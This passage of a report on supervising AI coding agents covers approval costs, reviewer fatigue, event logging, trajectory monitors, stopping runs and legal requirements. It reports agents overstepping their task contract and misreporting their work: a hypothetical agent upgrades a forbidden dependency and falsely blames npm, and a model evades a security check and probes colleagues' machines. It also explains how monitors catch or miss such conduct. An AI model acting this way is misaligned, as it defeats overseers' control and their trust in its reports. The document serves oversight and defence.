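Here p is the chance that the action is harmful, d is the chance that the reviewer catches a harmful action, L is the loss avoided by catching it, and c is the cost of the review, which includes more than reading time. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) mathematically models several tasks competing for one person's attention, and counts the delay to the task, the interruption and the time spent answering as separate costs.

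The following figures are invented, except that the command's value for d is the testers' catch rate:

| | p | d | L | p × d × L | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine command | 0.001 | 0.136 | $200 | $0.03 | $0.50 |
| Package release | 0.02 | 0.5 | $20,000 | $200 | $40 |

The approval prompt for the command costs about 18 times as much as it saves. Even a perfect reviewer would save only $0.20, so more careful review would not make the prompt worthwhile. The release review saves five times its cost and is worthwhile as long as d is above 0.1.

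p and L should reflect the other controls in place. A classifier that blocks most harmful commands lowers p for the commands it allows, and a sandbox or backup lowers L. The same command may therefore warrant an approval prompt on an unprotected laptop but not in a container.

The rule so far treats each request separately, but an extra prompt can lower d for all the others. Suppose 60 routine prompts tire the maintainer so much that d for the release falls from 0.5 to 0.3. The release review is then worth $120 instead of $200. The 60 prompts waste about $28 on their own account and another $80 at the release. A fuller rule is therefore:

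p × d × L > c + the value lost from other reviews

If d fell to 0.05, about where the testers were after 50 prompts, the release review would be worth $20, half its cost. This assumes that tiredness from approving commands carries over to a release, which is more plausible if both happen in the same afternoon. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) deals with competition between requests by giving the agent a fixed number of questions per session, so a trivial question uses up the chance to ask a better one.

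The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are mostly guesses. When Turan had a language model play three kinds of reviewer, the three agreed only moderately about which of the 125 actions were risky. One called 87 safe, and another called 45 safe. The rule is still useful for comparing cases that differ by a factor of a thousand, as these two do, but it is too imprecise to decide close ones.

It can also give the wrong answer if the person applying it counts only their own losses. The maintainer bears the burden of review, but a bad release mostly harms people who install the package. Some losses, such as exposing a stranger's medical history, have no agreed price. A project can simply require approval for actions that risk such losses.

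### Whether reviewers can keep up

Asking for approval only at important moments does not help if agents produce those moments faster than people can deal with them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at a software company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, active developers were opening 2.09 times as many pull requests as before the announcement. Adoption of AI tools was not random, and the paper's more cautious estimate is that the tools were associated with a 1.46-fold increase.

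The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times but the number of reviewers only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, while the share with an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 percent. The share with written comments from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The median reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment, which strongly suggests that reviewers had a fixed amount of attention to give.

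Yet the measured quality of the code barely changed. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, although by one of their counts it fell from 91 to 85 percent. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly. One explanation is that many of the lost reviews had caught little, in which case they failed the cost rule and the company was right to drop them. The other is that these measures are too coarse. The merge rate is a poor measure of quality once reviewers have become more lenient, and a faulty change can't be reversed until someone notices the fault. The researchers conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse, but they cannot rule out slower damage such as code that is harder to maintain.

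Human review of agents' work is also uncommon in open-source projects. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents on GitHub and found no recorded review for 61 percent. AI tools alone reviewed most of the others. By the paper's counts, a person took part in reviewing about 16 percent of the total.

In projects with pull requests from both agents and humans, people took part in reviewing 30 percent of the agents' pull requests and 31 percent of the humans'. But about a quarter of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2 percent on humans' pull requests. A count of human comments can therefore overstate how much independent checking people do.

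Who runs the agents may matter more than whether AI wrote the code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) studied open-source AI projects at 224 organisations. Pull requests with traces of AI use were typically less likely to get a human review, by a median of 8.1 percentage points, but weighting the results by contributor eliminated the gap. For people who operate fleets of agents, the review rate fell from about 50 percent in early 2024, before such tools were in use, to below 30 percent. Even the earlier rate was lower than that of other contributors.

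Review also doesn't always go where the risk is greatest. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that projects approved AI-assisted contributions faster and with less scrutiny when they came from developers with little ownership of the code than when they came from core members. The studies disagree about how much work each review involves. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which AI-generated code went through 11.8 percent more rounds. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in rounds, although AI-authored pull requests took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to a merge.

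A release reviewer can therefore tire too, so moving every approval to the gate would just shift the problem there. To limit the reviewer's load, projects can use GitHub's safe outputs to cap the number of pull requests an agent opens in one run, and a maintainer can combine several small fixes into one release. Projects can also decide in advance which pull requests may go through without a person's approval, as He and colleagues recommend, so that the decision doesn't depend on how busy reviewers are.

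A project also needs to know when its reviewers have stopped noticing errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) warns that reviewers can become saturated long before any visible failure. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and counting how many the user misses. The maintainer could have a colleague occasionally put a stray file into a staged package, provided that npm cannot release that package even if the maintainer approves it. This would give a direct estimate of d, otherwise the hardest number in the cost rule to find.

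### Three rival policies

Some people prefer to approve every action, which makes sense for short tasks such as a ten-command repair to a live database. Yan's results partly support this, since the participants who answered every prompt blocked more excessive actions than either of the other groups, but they had only 18 actions to judge. The policy stops working when there are hundreds of commands, most of them harmless and many hard to read.

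Others would have a person approve only the outputs. In the Understanding AI article, the writer often did not understand the commands Claude Code wanted to run, and began to give blanket permission for common ones. The article recommends putting each agent in a sandbox that contains only what its task needs, waiting for the result and discarding it if it is no good. For the date fix, this comes close to the placement argument, because the agent can do little harm inside a sealed copy of the project. It doesn't work for an agent that manages a shared cluster or answers customers' emails, because the agent's actions are the output. It also relies on final review to catch every mistake. The article predicts that programmers will spend the time they save on more reviewing, but at the company He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer wrote no more comments than before.

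The third policy is to leave most approvals to models. Auto mode's error rates support this for routine commands, and it avoids interruptions that slow people down. Anthropic says that business users of auto mode produce about 25 percent more pull requests, though people who choose it may differ from those who don't. Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, reports that its classifier blocks around 4 percent of the actions it reviews and that about 7 percent of chats lead to an interruption. Experienced users seem to move toward this policy on their own. In Anthropic's data from early 2026, new users approved everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions and the most experienced in over 40 percent. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, which suggests many of them were still watching.

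This policy conflicts with the placement argument only over the few actions that matter most. As classifiers improve, fewer harmful actions will reach the person, and human checks for errors will become less valuable. But an approval can also be a choice with no correct answer for a classifier to find. A model can judge whether the maintainer authorised a release of the date fix, but it is still the maintainer's choice whether to change the package's behaviour for everyone who relies on it.

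## Supervision: seeing, stopping and answering for the work

If the date fix breaks somebody's booking system, its owner will want to know what happened, and the maintainer will need more than a list of approvals to explain it. Supervision is a responsible person's ability to see what an agent is doing, judge it, stop it and answer for it. Each of the four controls supplies part of that ability:

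| Control | What it contributes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Task contract | A standard for judging the work, and conditions under which it must stop | Whether the agent has kept to the terms |
| Permission scope | Limits, a record of refused actions, and credentials that someone can revoke | How the agent uses the access it has |
| Sandbox | Limits on damage while nobody is watching, and a record of refused connections | Whether the work inside the boundary is any good |
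| Release gate | A point at which someone decides, and a record of the decision | What happened before that point |

Somebody still has to look at the records and have the authority to act on them.

### Approval without supervision

A maintainer who answers four approval requests during a run of 500 tool calls has seen less than one percent of the calls. Approving a command also does not let the maintainer stop it once it is running or show what it did. A person who watches a run live and can interrupt it may supervise hundreds of edits without approving any.

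A reflexive approval can make responsibility harder to establish, because the record shows a person's name beside a decision that the person never really made. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), compares such approvals with a known attack on logins, in which an intruder sends a user repeated confirmation requests until the user accepts one. Organisations ask people to approve agents' actions partly to ensure non-repudiation, which means that nobody can later credibly deny having authorised an act. NIST argues that if users click "allow" just to keep the work moving, the approvals undermine the accountability they were meant to provide.

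An organisation also needs a rule for when the approver is away. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends denying an action by default if supervisors are unreachable or no approval policy covers it.

### The records an agent should leave

Ordinary security logs record that a process started, a file changed or a program attempted a connection. As OpenAI points out, they do not show what the user had asked for or why the agent acted. Codex can therefore export its own events, including:

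- the user's prompts
- decisions to approve or refuse tool calls
- the results of tool calls
- the use of MCP servers, which are programs that connect an agent to other services
- connections that the network proxy allowed or refused.

OpenAI uses both kinds of log. When its security software reports that Codex has done something unusual on an employee's machine, a separate AI agent looks up the original request, the approvals, the results and any refused network requests. It then passes its analysis to the security team, which decides whether the behaviour was expected, a harmless mistake or something more serious. The team doesn't have to read thousands of events, but it depends on the agent to select the ones that matter.

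A log is good evidence only if the agent could not have changed it. OpenAI's sample settings send the events to a collecting program on the same machine, and an organisation can forward them from there to a central store. A CLI agent with access to the user's whole account might be able to alter a copy kept on the laptop, so the maintainer should rely on the central copy. IMDA similarly recommends that nobody be able to delete the record of a failed run.

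Logs can also expose sensitive information. NIST notes that credentials often end up unprotected in them, and a full record of prompts may include private code or customers' details. Fewer people should therefore be able to read the log than use the agent.

### Reconstructing a disputed change

Suppose the maintainer runs the date fix in Codex on a laptop. The pull request contains the corrected parser, the new test and the changelog entry. It also changes `package.json` to move a dependency, here called `tz-names`, from version 2 to version 3, which the contract forbids. In its final message, the agent says npm updated the file while installing the listed dependencies. The maintainer doesn't remember agreeing to an upgrade.

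In simplified form, the exported events might look like this:

| Time | Event | Content |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | User prompt | The request, with the full task contract |
| 10:03 | Approval decision | `npm ci`: approved by the user |
| 10:04 | Tool result | `npm ci`: finished without errors |
| 10:15 | Tool result | `npm test`: one existing test failed, with an error inside `tz-names` |
| 10:16 | Approval decision | `npm install tz-names@3`: approved by the user |
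| 10:16 | Network decision | npm's registry: allowed |
| 10:17 | Tool result | `npm install tz-names@3`: finished without errors |
| 10:18 | Network decision | The website of `tz-names`: refused |
| 10:24 | Tool result | `npm test`: all tests passed |

The agent's explanation is wrong, because `npm ci` installs exactly what the project lists and never edits `package.json`. A different command made the upgrade 12 minutes later, after a test had failed. Under the contract, the agent should have stopped at that point and reported that the fix seemed to need a file outside the list.

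The log also records that the maintainer approved the upgrade at 10:16. Approving one command did not change the contract, so the maintainer can still reject the edit, but cannot claim that the agent made it in secret. At 10:18 the sandbox refused a connection that the agent was probably making to read about the new version, so the passing tests are the only evidence that version 3 is safe to use.

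The maintainer can reject the change without knowing why the agent blamed npm. The events do not show why, and even a record of the model's reasoning might not settle it. IMDA warns that such reasoning may not faithfully explain what the agent did.

An agent's own report is not evidence of what it did, because the model generates it like any other text and the harness does not check it against the events. Agents have reported work as finished when it failed most of its tests. The exported events come from the software that carried out the commands, which records each command whether or not the model mentions it later. IT Brew's *7 tried-and-true controls for agentic AI* suggests that agents or the platforms running them write a plain text file of their outputs at each stage of a task. Such a file is a record only if the platform writes it, because a file written by the agent is another self-report,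 useful for little more than following the work.

Even a good event log has gaps. The entry for `npm test` shows that the tests passed, but not every file that the test script opened. The maintainer would need the operating system's records to see them all, which is a reason to keep those records as well as the log.

### Monitoring the whole trajectory

The maintainer read the log after the run had ended. If a run lasts days, waiting until the end may be far too late. In July 2026, OpenAI described a monitor it had built for a long-running model after incidents during internal use.

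OpenAI gives two main reasons for not judging each action separately. It found that its models got worse at remembering instructions as runs grew longer, so a limit stated on the first day might have little effect by the third. A sequence of acceptable steps can also lead to a result that nobody would have approved, and in one internal case a model got past a security check this way.

The monitor works as follows:

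1. It reviews the trajectory as it develops, looking for signs that the model is getting around a user's instruction or a safety boundary.
2. If it finds such signs, it can pause the session and alert the user.
3. The user examines the actions so far, with the help of better displays that OpenAI added at the same time.
4. If the alarm was false, the user lets the work continue.

The monitor interrupts the user only when something looks suspicious, and the user can then see what led up to it. The monitor also depends less on the wording of any single command than an approval prompt does.

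To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of internal tasks in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the ones they missed to be low severity. One missed action was a command that would have ended every process the model was allowed to end on a machine. It did no harm because it timed out. In another case, without good reason, the model looked around its user's machines and tried to enter some belonging to colleagues.

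OpenAI did not publish the number of tasks in the replay, the share of bad actions caught before and after the change, or how it graded severity. It had also retrained the model and changed what users could see, so the result does not isolate the monitor's contribution. The tasks came from the incidents that prompted the new safeguards, which makes the test easier than one based on unfamiliar failures. OpenAI cautions that a replayed run may not repeat the original behaviour.

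The most serious omission is the rate of false alarms. Suppose, using invented figures, that one session in 1,000 goes wrong and a monitor catches 90 percent of bad sessions but also pauses 2 percent of good ones. It would pause about 21 of every 1,000 sessions, and only about one of those would have a real problem. Users who had dismissed 20 false alarms might well dismiss the real one, which would bring back approval fatigue in another form. OpenAI says its first version was deliberately conservative and that it has since been reducing unnecessary interruptions, which suggests there were enough of them to be a nuisance.

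OpenAI saw no serious circumvention in the several weeks between restoring access and publishing this account. That is encouraging, but the period was short and covered only limited internal use of one model.

IMDA recommends deciding in advance what each kind of alert should trigger. A low-priority alert can wait for a scheduled review, while a serious one can halt the agent until a person has looked at it. In the package example, a refused connection to a documentation site could wait until the end of the run, but an attempt to read the npm token should stop the run at once.

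### Stopping a run and repairing the damage

Stopping an agent takes more than closing its window. The agent may have started other programs, handed work to other agents or queued jobs on a remote machine, and these can continue after the model has stopped. A maintainer who discovers a problem should generally take these steps:

1. End the run, together with every process and job it started.
2. Revoke the agent's credentials.
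3. Save the log and a copy of the workspace before changing anything, because restoring old files can destroy the evidence.
4. Restore what can be restored.
5. Tell anyone whose data or software may have suffered.

If someone may have stolen a credential, the first step is to revoke it. NIST notes that any person or program holding an ordinary access token can use it, so ending the agent's run would not stop a thief. Some services accept a signed token until it expires, without checking with the issuer that it is still valid, so revocation may not take effect immediately.

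If the agent has been using the maintainer's own credentials, the maintainer has to replace them everywhere, possibly during an emergency release.

A sudden stop can cause damage too. An agent halfway through converting a database may leave some records in the old format and some in the new. For such work, the contract should list the points where it is safe to stop, and the person in charge should know how to return to the most recent one.

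How much the maintainer can undo depends on how far the work has travelled:

| What the agent did | Remedy | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Edited files on its own branch | Discard the branch | Nothing, if the project's history is intact |
| Opened a public pull request | Close it | Whatever readers have copied or learned |
| Released a faulty version on npm | Publish a corrected version and warn users | Copies already installed |
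| Exposed a token | Revoke it | Anything someone did with it beforehand |
| Sent private data to a stranger | Ask for its deletion | The stranger's knowledge, and any copies |

For the last rows of the table, as for OpenAI's speedrun result, stopping quickly is no substitute for a gate.

The maintainer can rehearse a stop on a disposable project in a few minutes. After the maintainer interrupts a long task, no processes should remain, the agent's token should no longer work, and the project should be back in its earlier state. Larger organisations also need people who can do the work without the agent. IMDA warns that staff may lose basic operational knowledge as agents take over routine tasks, leaving them unable to carry out a critical process when the agent is unavailable.

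### Who answers for the work

Ben Beath, chief AI officer at the Microsoft services provider Avanade, told IT Brew that he does not let an agent go live without a clearly identified person to contact if it breaks. He said that asking who this is often produces no real answer. A contact who cannot stop the agent or revoke its access can only pass on the complaint, so an agent's owner should have the power and time to do both.

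Each agent also needs its own identity. IMDA recommends that this identity be unique and cryptographically verifiable, and that a central register list all agents' identities and permissions. Each identity should be traceable to a supervising agent, a human user or a department. Records should show whether the agent was acting independently or for a particular person. If an identity can be traced only to another agent or a department, a named person still needs to be responsible for the agent, because somebody has to decide whether to stop a run.

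NIST warns that running agents under a local user's account undermines non-repudiation. For example, if the agent in the disputed upgrade had used the maintainer's GitHub account, GitHub would have shown the change to `package.json` as the maintainer's own.

Responsibility is harder to assign when a person approved something without understanding it. The maintainer approved `npm install tz-names@3` despite having written the contract that forbade it. If people could disown any approval they had not read, approvals would be worthless as a record of responsibility. But the prompt was one line among many similar ones, and it did not refer to the contract.

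IMDA holds both the organisation and the people who oversee an agent accountable, and it expects the organisation to make oversight feasible. Approval requests should be short and make the risk clear. For example, when CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, proposes a complex command, it explains in plain language what the command will do and mentions any side effects. Reviewers should have training and enough expertise to judge the work. People who produce software from plain-language requests may lack that expertise.

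People outside the project had no influence over how the prompt looked or how tired the maintainer was, so they can reasonably hold the maintainer, or the company that runs the agent, fully responsible. Inside a company, blame should depend on whether the approver had the information, time and authority to refuse. If any of these was missing, whoever set up the approval process shares the responsibility, and disciplining the approver will not prevent the next mistake.

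To find such problems early, IMDA suggests measuring how often people reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take to respond. Neither measurement is conclusive. A low rejection rate is as ambiguous as it was for Claude Code's prompts. Two seconds is long enough to approve `npm test` but too short to consider a package release, so response times are most informative when an organisation compares them within one kind of decision.

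### What laws and official guidance require

The European Union's AI Act contains the most direct legal requirement for oversight. Under European Commission's *Article 14*, the design of a high-risk AI system must allow people to oversee it. The law firms Mishcon de Reya and activeMind.legal reproduce the text, which lists what the overseers must be able to do, as appropriate and proportionate:

- understand the system's relevant capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
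- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

These abilities correspond closely to seeing, judging and stopping. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The provision on automation bias is weaker than the others, because a reviewer can know about the bias and still give way to it after 50 prompts.

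The Act is binding law, but Article 14 does not apply yet. The rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that the EU published in July 2026 postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems in listed fields such as biometrics, employment, education, migration and access to essential services, and from August 2, 2028 to AI that forms part of products under EU safety legislation. The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), gives delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities among its reasons.

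Agents doing most ordinary coding work, such as fixing a date parser, are in neither group. The amendment also clarifies that an AI system intended solely for user assistance or automation does not perform a safety function. A coding assistant should therefore not become high-risk merely because its user writes software for a regulated machine, although the machine's manufacturer still has to make the product safe. A different purpose could change the classification. For example, a company that used an AI system to rate its developers from their agents' logs might come under the rules on employment.

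One duty in the Act does apply to ordinary workflows. Organisations that provide or use AI systems must take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. The amendment softened this duty, which previously required organisations to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy.

Singapore's framework is non-binding guidance. The government launched it in January 2026, and MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* calls it a "living document". IMDA published version 1.5 in May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it in June. Unlike Article 14, the framework deals directly with coding agents. One of its cases is GovTech, the agency that builds Singapore's digital government services, which gave coding agents to its own employees first. GovTech limited the agents to lower-risk systems and barred them from connecting to MCP servers. Before extending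 access to other agencies, it set up central logging and a list of approved servers. It also let users choose sandboxes in which agents could run some commands without asking, because constant requests had burdened the people approving them.

NIST's work is at an earlier stage. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), a draft concept paper from February, proposed a project on applying existing identity standards to agents. The paper consists mostly of questions, including how to make agents' logs tamper-proof, how to connect an agent's action to a person's authorisation, and how to revoke an agent's keys. It lists software development and deployment as one possible use. The planned result is a voluntary practice guide with worked examples.

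The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the description of a talk scheduled for November. NIST's cybersecurity centre has since published a summary of the comments and is still accepting more (NCCoE, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*). (The page now uses "SI", for "Super Intelligence", where the paper had "AI".) The centre has not yet published a project description, so a team that wants to give its agents separate identities this year will have to work from existing standards such as OAuth.
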